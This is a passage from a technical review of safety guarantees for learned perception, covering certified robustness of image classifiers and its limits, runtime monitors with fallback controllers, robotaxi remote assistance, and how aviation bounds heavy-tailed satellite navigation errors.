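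These certificates were all correct. Images near the altered one would get the same label, but the original image was not near it. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that users should be cautious about treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right.

### Fog, frost and other corruptions

Bad weather also changes images enough to put them outside the ball. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They measured the average certified radius, counting an image's radius as zero whenever the classifier labeled it wrongly.

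This average fell by 35% to 75% for corruptions that change large areas of the image smoothly, such as fog and frost. It fell much less for fine-grained corruptions, which resemble the Gaussian noise used to train these classifiers. Other classifiers, trained to resist attacks but without certificates, remained accurate on the foggy images, so those images were not simply too hard to recognize. Training on a wider range of distortions reduced the problem.

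The measure combines accuracy with radius, so a fall of 50% does not mean that half the labels became wrong. The certificates remained valid because each one describes the image that the classifier received, foggy or not. The conformal bounds for spacecraft images, by contrast, lost their coverage when the lighting changed. But the certified accuracy that a manufacturer measures on clear images gives little indication of how many labels will be both correct and certified in fog.

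### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a limited number of digits. The certificate therefore applies to a mathematical model of the classifier that differs slightly from the program that runs.

Voráček and Hein built a classifier that gets a false certificate from randomized smoothing because of rounding. Its input is a single brightness value, and it reacts to traces that rounding leaves when a computer adds noise to one particular value. Randomized smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around that value, although an input only 0.8 away got a different label. Voráček and Hein also proved that a classifier can receive certificates with a radius of 3 for all of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance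 of 1.

The classifiers in these examples were designed to fail. For ordinary image classifiers, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and ones that account for rounding. They worry that a dishonest company could obtain impressive certificates on a known test set, much as some carmakers programmed their engines to pass emissions tests. Their corrected method prevents this for images and takes almost no extra computing time.

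Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied certificates based on Lipschitz constants. Rounding can make a network's outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are, so the program that runs has no Lipschitz constant. Murray searched for pairs of images that would disprove the certificates of three image classifiers. The search found none at the radii normally used for these classifiers, but it did find false certificates at radii of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter to users.

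The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the network's weights. Altered weights made the rounding errors about a million times larger without affecting the exact calculation. The altered classifier for handwritten digits was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. At least 24 of the 9,549 certificates issued for its 10,000 test images were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

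Rounding is therefore a minor concern for engineers who trained the network themselves, but a serious one for anyone certifying a network from someone else. Murray calculates a separate limit on the rounding error and requires the score difference to exceed that as well. The check takes milliseconds per image and reduces certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. Murray proved the method correct with a computer proof checker, but the experiments used a separate program that has no such proof.

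### Certificates for rotations and lighting

One response to the criticism that certified balls are too small is to certify other kinds of change. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes thousands of pixel values, so the rotated image lies far outside a normal ball, but the angle alone describes the rotation. A certificate can therefore cover a range of angles instead of a distance between images.

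*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) adds a layer in front of the network that turns an angle, a brightness or a colour shift into the altered image. Existing verification tools can then treat that value as the input. For the changes tested, this method certified ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large as those obtained by converting the same changes into pixel distances.

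Testing a classifier at many rotation angles does not prove that it is safe at every angle. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that even a million angles between 0° and 90° leave gaps of about 0.00009°, and the classifier could fail inside one of them. Patches that hide part of the image are easier to check because they have a limited number of positions and sizes, so a computer can try them all. But this check covers only patches whose appearance is known in advance, so it does not protect against an attacker who can print any pattern on a sticker.

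*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) also certified an ImageNet classifier against rotation, by combining randomized smoothing with a limit on how much the image can change between sampled angles. This is similar to the smoothness argument for testing a car at closely spaced positions. For 30.4% of images, the classifier gave the right label and was certified to keep it under every rotation of up to 30° either way. Protection against image changes is useful because ordinary classifiers can be very sensitive to them. Random brightness changes of up to 40%, for example, reduced one uncertified ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

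These certificates extend the threat model only to changes that someone has described mathematically. A certificate for rotation and brightness still doesn't cover a sticker designed to fool the classifier, and it probably doesn't cover most real fog.

### The dispute over small perturbations

Mangal and colleagues accept that norm-bounded certificates have had little clear effect in practice and that companies deploy uncertified models anyway. They defend the research by calling resistance to small changes a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. A classifier that fails when an image changes imperceptibly cannot be safe, although resisting such changes is not enough to make it safe.

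They also argue that there is no good formal alternative to a norm. Ideally, a certificate would cover every image that looks the same to a person, but nobody can define that set mathematically. A second neural network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker could fool that network too. A norm has an exact definition, and methods developed for it have helped researchers certify classifiers against rotations and other changes.

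Supporters of certificates also argue that defences without proofs have repeatedly worked against known attacks and then failed against new ones. A certificate ends this cycle for attacks inside the certified ball, because it holds even against methods nobody has invented yet.

Cullen and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics, but they object that words such as "guaranteed" lead people to expect more than it provides, and that a company with a certified model may neglect its other defences. They call this "security theater". They also argue that certificates can give attackers useful information, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

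They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that the false confidence could outweigh the benefit. Whether it does depends on how companies behave, and the paper gives no evidence that certificates have made any company less careful. It does show that certificates, as usually presented, are easy to misunderstand, because readers can easily mistake a claim that a label is stable for a claim that it is correct.

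Both papers treat protection against small changes as incomplete, and they differ mainly on whether it is worth promoting despite this. The answer seems to depend on the attacker. An attacker who can alter a digital image directly but has to avoid detection fits the threat model fairly well. The minimal requirement of resisting small changes is less relevant when an attacker puts stickers on road signs, because a classifier could resist every imperceptible change and still misread the sign.

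### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

The computation that certificates require is another obstacle to using them in practice. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed replacing the certificate for each image with a check that takes much less computation but can be wrong. It adds noise to the image once, runs the classifier, and approves the image if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

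They set the threshold with a few hundred unlabelled images. They run the full smoothing certificate on each image to find the ones it cannot certify, then choose a threshold that rarely approves those images, with an allowance for what an attacker could do inside the ball. This limits false approvals, meaning images that the check approves although an attack has changed their label, to at most 5% of future images on average.

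For a standard network on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the results were:

| | Full smoothing | Cheaper check |
|---|---|---|
| Images certified or approved | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Of all images, those that also had the right label | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| Network runs per image | 2,000 | 51 |

Fifty of the 51 runs determine the label, and the check uses only the remaining one. The estimated rate of false approvals was 2.3%, well within the limit. The gap between the check and full smoothing widens at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, the check approved 29.0% of images, while full smoothing certified 54.7%.

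The 5% is a share of all images, including those the check rejects. If the check approves 56% of all images, up to 9% of the approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. The rate can also be higher for particular kinds of image. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which images need the full certificate.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the worst change within the ball, but only if the original images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker who can also choose the original image could look for one that the check wrongly approves and use it repeatedly.

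## Noticing during operation that the bound has failed

A car in traffic cannot compare its estimate of the distance to an obstacle with the true distance, so it can only check for signs that tend to accompany large errors, such as an image unlike those in the training data. Comparing readings from redundant sensors, a method aviation relies on, can also expose some errors. When these checks suggest a large error, the controller can widen its safety margin and continue, or it can stop using the perception module and switch to a fallback, such as braking to a halt.

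### Widening the margin when perception is uncertain

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) replaces the fixed ε in the measurement-robust barrier condition with a margin that grows with an uncertainty score, Unc(y). The score should be low for sensor data that resemble the training data and high for unfamiliar data. Yun and Azizan tried two ways of computing it. The first, a deep ensemble, uses the variance in the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points. The second, SCOD, needs only one network. It stores a summary of the curvature of the network's loss function on the training data, and gives a high score when a new input's curvature doesn't match.

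To calibrate the margin, Yun and Azizan take cases with a known true state and divide the error in each part j of the state by the score. They keep the largest ratio:

φ_j = max |x̂_j − x_j| / Unc(y)

During operation, the margin is this ratio multiplied by the current score:

ε(y) = ‖φ‖ × Unc(y)

Suppose the largest ratio for the braking car is 0.3 m per unit of score. A score of 5 gives the familiar 1.5 m margin. If fog raises the score to 12, the margin becomes 3.6 m and the car starts braking at 22.35 m instead of 20.25 m.

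Yun and Azizan simulated a small race car with lidar driving towards a goal behind an obstacle. They trained its perception network on round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m, then tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. They did 1,000 runs with each filter.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
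| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

They also simulated a four-legged robot with a camera, whose network was trained on high-contrast scenes with a sphere. In washed-out scenes that imitated fog, with a cube as the obstacle, the robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF.

The ordinary filter makes no allowance for perception error, so these results show that a margin helps, but not that an adaptive margin is better than a fixed one. A large enough fixed margin might have prevented the same collisions, though it would cause unnecessary caution around familiar obstacles. For familiar obstacles, Yun and Azizan report results only for the ordinary filter.

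The two scores produced very different margins. At the average SCOD score for familiar scans, the race car's distance margin is about 16 cm. Unfamiliar obstacles raised that score about 2.5 times, which widens the margin to about 40 cm. They often raised the ensemble's score tenfold or more, which widens its margin from about 18 cm to at least 1.8 m and explains why the car got stuck so often.

SCOD's margin was too small for the safety theorem to apply. Its interval for the distance to the obstacle contained the true distance in only 20.6% of time steps, and its interval for the obstacle's direction contained the true direction in 54.4%. The car probably avoided collisions because its barrier function tolerates distance errors. The function requires the car to point away from the centre of an obstacle by at least arcsin(r/d), where r is the obstacle's radius and d its distance. For a radius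 of 1 m, this angle is 11.5° at 5 m and 9.6° at 6 m, so a one-metre error changes it by only about 2°. Yun and Azizan describe their safety assurances as empirical and say that high coverage was not their goal.

### The confident errors that calibration discards

The ratio of error to score can be large because of a large error or a score close to zero, so a single calibration case with a very low score can inflate every margin. To prevent this, Yun and Azizan discard all cases whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average. This removed 5,924 of the race car's 40,000 cases with SCOD, and 3,045 of the four-legged robot's 10,000 cases with the ensemble.

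When Yun and Azizan kept all the cases, the race car's distance ratio rose from 0.037 to 0.086 and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. By their figures, the case responsible was between four and five standard deviations from the average score. If its score was low, as they suggest, its distance error was only about 6 to 12 cm. The same ratio gives a margin of about 90 cm when applied to the high scores of unfamiliar scans, so discarding this case seems reasonable.

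But the rule depends only on the score, so it would also discard a 5 m error with a score near zero from the calibration data. Such an error is especially dangerous because the model is confident and wrong, so the margin will be small if the error occurs again on the road. If all 40,000 cases remained, a new case from the same distribution would have at most a 1 in 40,001 chance of exceeding the largest ratio. After the filtering, a similar limit applies only to cases whose scores fall within the retained range. For the other 15% or so, there is no limit on how often the error exceeds the margin.

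The rule also discards unusually high scores. The unfamiliar obstacles had SCOD scores about nine standard deviations above the calibration average, so their margin depends on extending a straight line far beyond the data. If the margin had a constant part, a + b × Unc(y), harmless low-score cases would not inflate b and would not need to be discarded. This margin still would not cover confident errors larger than a.

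### Acting on the riskiest possible state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a set of possible states instead of a margin around one estimate. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, produces a different state estimate each time it processes the same perception output. These estimates form the set, and the controller acts as if the riskiest one were true. If the braking car's estimated distance is 22 m and the set runs from 19 to 24 m, the car brakes as it would at 19 m.

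This works only if the states can be ordered by risk so that any action that keeps the system safe from a riskier state also keeps it safe from a less risky one. Distance to an obstacle ahead provides such an order for braking. There may be no such order for steering, because the possible states can require opposite turns.

The tests covered 54 simulated scenarios in which a car followed another vehicle and kept to its lane, with three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the real perception software. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased driving time by an average of only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was outside the set at some point, which breaks the theorem's assumption. On new data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases.

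Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another controller had none on the same tracks in the same weather. The controller therefore affects how much harm a missed state does, perhaps because it determines what the camera captures next.

### Control beyond the training data

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) extends conformal prediction to states far from the calibration data. It bounds errors in a learned model of the vehicle's motion, not errors in perception. Each calibration case gets a weight of ρ^d, where d is its distance from the planned state and action and ρ is usually below 1. The new case gets a weight of 1 and counts as an infinite error. The bound is the smallest value that covers a share 1 − α of the total weight.

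Suppose ρ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 calibration cases, all 3 units away. Their total weight is 125, so the new case has 1/126 of the weight, or 0.8%, and a 95% bound is finite. If the cases are 6 units away, the new case has 6% of the weight and the 95% bound is infinite. This is useful because the method gives no finite bound when the data are too distant.

A finite bound still assumes that errors change smoothly, meaning that the probability of any event involving the error score differs by at most λd between two points a distance d apart. Coverage at the planned point can then fall short of its target by up to 2λ times the weighted average distance. In the example with cases 3 units away, the shortfall is at most about 6 percentage points if λ is 0.01 and 60 points if λ is 0.1. Data from the familiar region cannot show what λ is outside it, and the assumption may fail within a metre when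 a car drives from dry asphalt onto ice.

Srinivasan and colleagues simulated a car that had to cross a region without training data. Their method succeeded in all ten runs, compared with nine for a version with a bound of fixed shape and eight for a controller without margins. These differences are too small to be reliable. With a simulated quadcopter, their method succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four for the controller without margins.

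In another test, the motion model's errors exceeded the bound when the car started in unfamiliar territory, but gradually came back within it as the car added new observations to its calibration data. This works because the car can compare each predicted movement with the actual movement a moment later. A perception module usually has no true distance to compare its estimate with, so it cannot correct its bound this way.

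### Switching to a fallback

A wider margin still relies on the perception estimate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) instead describes a controller that always has a second plan in case the estimate becomes useless. The second plan needs only simpler measurements, such as speed from wheel sensors.

The fallback plan has to end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can stay safe without the perception module. For an aircraft on a runway, this can mean standing still. For a delivery drone, it can mean having landed in a field. At each step, the method works as follows:

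1. The controller assumes that the current estimate is within a chosen error bound.
2. It calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan with the same first action. The fallback must reach the recovery set safely for every permitted error and disturbance.
3. If the monitor stays silent at the next step, the controller makes new plans. If the alarm sounds, it carries out the fallback plan from the previous step, which does not depend on the suspect estimate.

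Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the perception error stays within its bound at every step before the alarm. After the alarm, the error can be any size, so the guarantee also holds for heavy-tailed errors. The difficulty is ensuring that the alarm sounds no later than the first time the error exceeds its bound.

#### Calibrating the alarm

Engineers have to choose a threshold for the monitor's anomaly score. Sinha and colleagues collect runs in which they know the true state. In each run where the error exceeds the bound, they record the score the first time this happens. With one score per run, the scores are independent and conformal prediction applies.

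With 99 recorded exceedances and a setting of δ = 5%, the alarm sounds when the score is above the fifth lowest of the 99. If a new exceedance comes from the same distribution, the monitor misses it with a probability of 5%. The general limit in the theorem is slightly looser. If A is the set of recorded scores, the probability that the whole run is safe is at least

1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of first exceedances in use differs from that in the calibration runs. It is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. It is zero if the environments come from the same distribution and engineers collect the calibration runs with the same controller, using the true state to trigger the fallback. Without further assumptions, TV has no useful upper limit. If the calibration covers rain and snow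 but the system encounters smoke, TV could be close to 1, and the guarantee would then be empty.

The calibration requires examples of failure, which are scarce for a good perception module. If one run in 1,000 contains an error larger than the bound, collecting 99 examples takes about 99,000 runs.

#### The taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then simulated runs in which the weather could deteriorate. The error bound was 1.3 m for distance from the centre line and 7° for heading. The fallback was to brake to a stop. For the anomaly score, they trained a second network to reproduce clear-weather images and measured how badly it reproduced each new image.

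The alarm, calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900, kept the rate of missed exceedances within the theoretical limit at every setting. It raised almost no false alarms, even when the permitted miss rate was as low as 5%. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

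This is good evidence that a small number of runs can calibrate a useful alarm. However, the bad weather was new only to the perception network. The weather in the calibration and test runs came from the same distribution, so the experiment did not test the alarm on a kind of failure that was missing from the calibration runs.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Many monitors learn only from normal data. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier's internal features to measure how far an image is from training images of the same class. It fits an extreme value distribution to the largest distances among the training images, and the classifier gives no answer when a new image is too far out in that distribution. This controls how often the monitor rejects normal images, but not how often a misclassified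 image lies close to the training data, because the calibration data contains no failures.

Atienza and colleagues prove a limited guarantee against attacks. Suppose images of two classes are at least s apart in feature space, the monitor accepts distances up to r, and the features move by at most K for each unit of change in the image. With high probability, an attack that starts from a training image and gets past the monitor must change the image by at least (s − r)/K. With s = 1, r = 0.4 and K = 10, that is 0.06. An attacker who makes a larger change can give the image features typical of the wrong class, and the monitor will then accept it. Atienza and colleagues also raise the possibility that r is larger than s, in which case the guarantee is empty.

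A deep ensemble has a similar weakness. Its score is high when its networks disagree, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all five report a clear road when a pedestrian is there, their outputs may be almost identical. The score is then low, and ATOM-CBF barely widens its margin.

False alarms also affect safety. If the monitor misses a share m of exceedances, and the fallback fails after a share f of alarms, then

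P(harm) ≤ P(exceedance) × m + P(alarm) × f

Suppose an exceedance occurs in one trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5% of them. The monitor raises an alarm in one trip in 100, and the fallback fails after 1% of alarms. The limit on harm is then 5 + 10 = 15 in 100,000 trips, compared with 100 without the monitor. Two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the fallback, mostly after false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the risk from the fallback but increase the number of missed exceedances.

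A monitor's false alarm rate per frame has to be extremely low. At ten frames a second, a rate of 0.1% would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

### A fallback within reach

An alarm is useful only if the system can still reach safety when it sounds. Sinha and colleagues show this with a simulated drone that has to cross a road on which it must not land. If the controller looks for a landing place only after the drone's vision fails, the drone may be above the road with no safe place within reach, and in the simulation it crash-landed there. Their controller slows the drone before the road and keeps the near side within reach until it finds a plan that reaches the far side.

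For the braking car at 15 m/s, the fallback is full braking, which needs no camera. If the alarm sounds one frame after the last good estimate, the car has already travelled 1.5 m. Allowing another 1.5 m for perception error, the last good reading must be at least 18.75 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 21.75 m to guarantee that the car stops in time. If the alarm sounds half a second after the last good estimate, the reading must be at least 27.75 m. If the alarm can be late, the car therefore has to start braking earlier even when perception is working.

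The measurements used by the fallback must also be unaffected by whatever disabled perception. Sinha and colleagues assume that they remain exact, which is plausible for wheel speed in fog but less so for a second camera facing the same glare. The recovery set must be safe to stay in as well. An aircraft can safely stay parked on an empty runway, but a car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit by another vehicle.

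The method provides no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. An aircraft can wait on the runway for someone to take over, but a commercial robotaxi has to start moving again, and companies use people to get it going.

### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Remote assistants are people who advise a driverless vehicle when its software is unsure what to do. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that robotaxis currently need them in all but very restricted settings. Remote assistance is safe only if the vehicle recognizes that it needs help and the assistant understands the situation, has enough time and control to resolve it, and gives the right answer.

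The assistant can take tens of seconds or longer to understand the situation, partly because they may need to review earlier events, such as whether the vehicle passed a "road closed" sign. A car at 15 m/s travels 300 m in 20 seconds, so it has to reach safety by itself before help arrives. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, calls this a safe holding pattern, which could mean pulling over or, for an aircraft, circling.

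In 2026 the office of US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote assistants. The companies reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, which the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, treats as a serious risk. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 4.5 m in 300 milliseconds, so the delay matters while the car is moving. Once it has stopped, the time the assistant needs to understand the scene matters much more. Several companies said that their vehicles typically pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time, but this assumes that the vehicle can pull over without advice.

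All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot tell how often the vehicles detect a problem. Even with that figure, outsiders would not know how often the vehicles fail to detect one.

A system can raise an alarm successfully and still fail afterwards, as happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash occurred.

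The companies had told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can do this when the advice conflicts with something it detects reliably, such as an obstacle in its path. But when it requests help because it cannot interpret a signal, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about that signal. Koopman makes the same point about a vehicle that cannot reliably identify the colour of a traffic light.

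Remote assistance can also fail when many vehicles need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they normally treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation. Requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some delayed responses added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile phone networks, which threatened the vehicles' connection to remote assistance when more of them needed it.

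Staffing for average demand leaves little protection against such an event. If 1,000 vehicles each send one request for help an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, about eight assistants are busy on average. If each vehicle sends a request every five minutes, the average rises to 100. Koopman urges companies to plan for these surges, including those from a hurricane or an earthquake.

Stopping may also be less safe for a fleet than for a single vehicle. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular vehicles first. A fallback designed for a single vehicle does not account for vehicles blocking each other.

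## How aviation bounds heavy-tailed errors

Satellite navigation engineers have worked on heavy-tailed errors for decades. Errors in the orbit and clock data that a satellite broadcasts usually shift a receiver's distance measurement by well under a metre, but occasionally by more than ten metres. Even so, pilots rely on these measurements to descend through cloud to 200 feet (about 60 m) above the runway.

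### A bound that the receiver recalculates in flight

A worst-case controller fixes the size of the largest error and leaves its probability open. Aviation fixes the probability and recalculates the size throughout the flight. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *IM-GIV*, explain the main terms:

- **Alert limit:** the largest position error that the operation can tolerate.
- **Protection level:** a bound on the position error, which the actual error may exceed unannounced only with a tiny stated probability.
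- **Hazardously misleading information:** an actual error above the alert limit while the protection level is below it, so that the pilot gets no warning.
- **Integrity risk:** the probability of hazardously misleading information within the time allowed for an alert.

The receiver cannot measure its actual error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. The pilot may continue if the protection level is lower, but if it is higher, the system indicates that guidance is unavailable, and the pilot has to use other instruments or break off the approach. According to the FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 89*, satellite guidance for one common type of approach is available when the protection level is below 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically.

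With a vertical alert limit of 35 m, these cases can arise:

| Protection level | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 4 m | Normal operation |
| 40 m | 4 m | Unavailable, although the position is good |
| 25 m | 30 m | Misleading, but within the alert limit |
| 25 m | 38 m | Hazardously misleading |

*Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a total integrity risk of one in ten million. If the vertical error were Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the protection level for that risk would be 5.33σ. When σ is 4 m, the protection level is 21 m and the approach can go ahead. If some satellites drop out of view and σ rises to 7 m, the protection level rises to 37 m and the system is unavailable.

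India's GAGAN system sends aircraft corrections for their satellite measurements. During disturbed conditions in April 2026, its vertical protection level rose above 150 m and peaked near 200 m, according to Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS Constellation Specific Monthly Analysis Summary April 2026* (2026). Under the American limits, approaches with vertical guidance would have been unavailable at those moments, even if the actual error was small.

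WAAS, the American equivalent, has had no recorded cases of hazardously misleading information since its public release, according to *Flying* magazine. The FAA publishes WAAS's accuracy, availability and a safety index every quarter, most recently for the end of 2025 in *WAAS PAN Report 95* (2026). The studies of learned perception have no comparable record from everyday service.

### Overbounding

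A receiver measures its distance to several satellites and calculates the position that best fits those distances. The error in the calculated height is a weighted sum of the distance errors, with weights that depend on where the satellites are. To calculate a protection level, the receiver needs a distribution for each distance error. The real distributions are irregular, and the channels to aircraft can carry only a few numbers to describe them.

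Engineers therefore replace each real distribution with an overbound, a simpler distribution that is never more optimistic. Bruce DeCleene of the FAA gave the first rigorous definition in 2000. Let F_e(x) be the probability that the real error is below x, and F_ob(x) the same probability under the overbound. Then

F_ob(x) ≥ F_e(x) wherever F_e(x) ≤ ½
F_ob(x) ≤ F_e(x) wherever F_e(x) > ½

The first inequality makes large negative errors at least as likely under the overbound as in reality, and the second does the same for large positive errors. If one error in 1,000 is below −10 m, a Gaussian overbound needs a standard deviation of at least 3.2 m, even when nearly all the other errors are smaller than half a metre.

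#### Why the property must survive addition

Pilots need a bound on the position error, which is a sum of distance errors, but engineers fit an overbound to each distance error separately. These overbounds are useful only if combining them gives a cautious model of the sum. The distribution of a sum of independent errors is the convolution of their distributions, so engineers say that convolution must preserve overbounding.

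Bounding only the tails does not achieve this, as Rife (2004) points out. Suppose two independent errors are each equally likely to lie anywhere between −6 m and 6 m. Neither ever exceeds 10 m in magnitude, so a model in which both are always zero passes any test of only the errors beyond 10 m. But the sum of the real errors exceeds 10 m in magnitude about 2.8% of the time, while the model puts the probability of this at zero.

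DeCleene's inequalities apply at every distance from the centre, but they don't by themselves guarantee that cautious models of individual errors give a cautious model of their sum. If one error is always 3 m in size and another always 1 m, each equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is always at least 2 m in size. Modelling the 1 m error as 3 m satisfies the inequalities, but the two modelled errors cancel half the time, so the model understates the chance that the sum is at least 2 m in size.

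DeCleene proved that this cannot happen if the real and the bounding distributions are both symmetric with a single peak. Real errors often don't meet this condition. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* notes that they can be biased, asymmetric or heavy-tailed. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions* explains that later methods use a pair of bounding distributions. One is shifted left and lies above F_e everywhere, while the other is shifted right and lies below it everywhere. The bound still holds when errors are added, even if their distributions are asymmetric or have several peaks, but the shifts make the protection level larger.

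The errors still have to be independent. *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk* calls this assumption reasonable when a receiver calculates each position from a single set of satellite measurements. The assumption is harder to justify when a Kalman filter combines measurements over time. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) reports one run of a combined satellite and inertial system in which 79.2% of horizontal errors exceeded three times the reported standard deviation, compared with 0.27% for a correct Gaussian model. The probable cause was a slowly changing error, such as ionospheric delay, that the model treated as independent noise in each measurement.

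### Satellite errors of up to 26 m

Yan and colleagues measured how heavy the tails are. They took the orbits and clock readings that GPS and Galileo satellites broadcast from 2020 to 2022 and compared them with precise values calculated afterwards. They then found the smallest Gaussian overbound for each satellite's errors.

| Satellite | Standard deviation | Largest error | σ of Gaussian overbound |
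|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo GSAT0206 | 0.28 m | 26 m | 5.35 m |
| GPS SVN63 | 0.46 m | 15 m | 3.49 m |

The largest error of the Galileo satellite GSAT0206 was more than 90 times the standard deviation. Most of its errors were within 2 m, but its overbound had to be 19 times as wide as its typical scatter to cover the few large ones. The errors of the GPS satellite SVN47 were close to Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.37 m and an overbound of 0.52 m. Galileo satellites generally had smaller typical errors than GPS satellites but larger extreme ones.

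Yan and colleagues simulated a day of satellite positions for 288 places around the world, with a vertical alert limit of 35 m. They compared Gaussian overbounds with heavier-tailed ones that join a narrow Gaussian centre to wide Gaussian tails. The table gives the share of cases in which the system was available and its protection level held.

| Satellites | Gaussian overbound | Heavier-tailed overbound |
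|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 86% | 94.8% |
| GPS and Galileo | About 54% | Over 92% |

With Gaussian overbounds, adding Galileo made the system much less available, even though it doubled the number of satellites. Earlier studies had found that the two constellations together could support such approaches worldwide. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the error models those studies assumed. One study used a σ of 0.96 m for Galileo, but bounding the measured errors required an average σ of 5.58 m.

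### A Cauchy centre with Gaussian tails

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, reduce the cost by using a different shape in each part of the distribution. The Cauchy distribution has a narrow peak and extremely heavy tails:

F(x) = ½ + (1/π) arctan(x/c)

where c sets the width. It might seem the natural choice for the tails, but Li and colleagues use it for the centre. Its tails are so heavy that even a narrow Cauchy distribution covers the moderately large errors, and a narrow one fits closely around the small errors. Far from the centre it becomes much too cautious, so they switch to a Gaussian there.

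For symmetric errors, the bound follows either the narrowest Cauchy or the narrowest Gaussian that satisfies DeCleene's inequalities, whichever is closer to the data. Switching directly from one curve to the other would make the probability density jump upwards, creating a second peak and breaking the condition for adding errors. Joining the two curves with a stretch of constant density avoids this.

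In one example, 90% of errors come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m and 10% from one with a standard deviation of 10 m. The resulting overbound follows a Cauchy curve with c = 0.83 m out to 12.8 m, and a Gaussian with σ = 8.72 m from 22.6 m outward.

In a simulated day with errors of this kind, the method reduced the vertical protection level by an average of 15% compared with a Gaussian overbound. Li and colleagues also tested a paired version on an hour of measurements from urban Hong Kong, where buildings reflect satellite signals. Its average vertical protection level was 21% lower than with an earlier heavy-tailed overbound and 47% lower than with a widely used Gaussian method. The vertical error was at most 2.89 m and never exceeded any of the protection levels.

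### What past data can say about larger errors

These protection levels were for an integrity risk of one in a billion, but the Hong Kong distribution came from 4,562 samples. If none of that many independent samples has an error beyond some value, the rule of three implies only that such errors occur less than about once in 1,500 cases. For rarer errors, down to one in a billion, the bound relies on the Gaussian tail. Li and colleagues also removed weak signals and satellites low in the sky before fitting, and they tested the bound on the same hour of data used for the fit.

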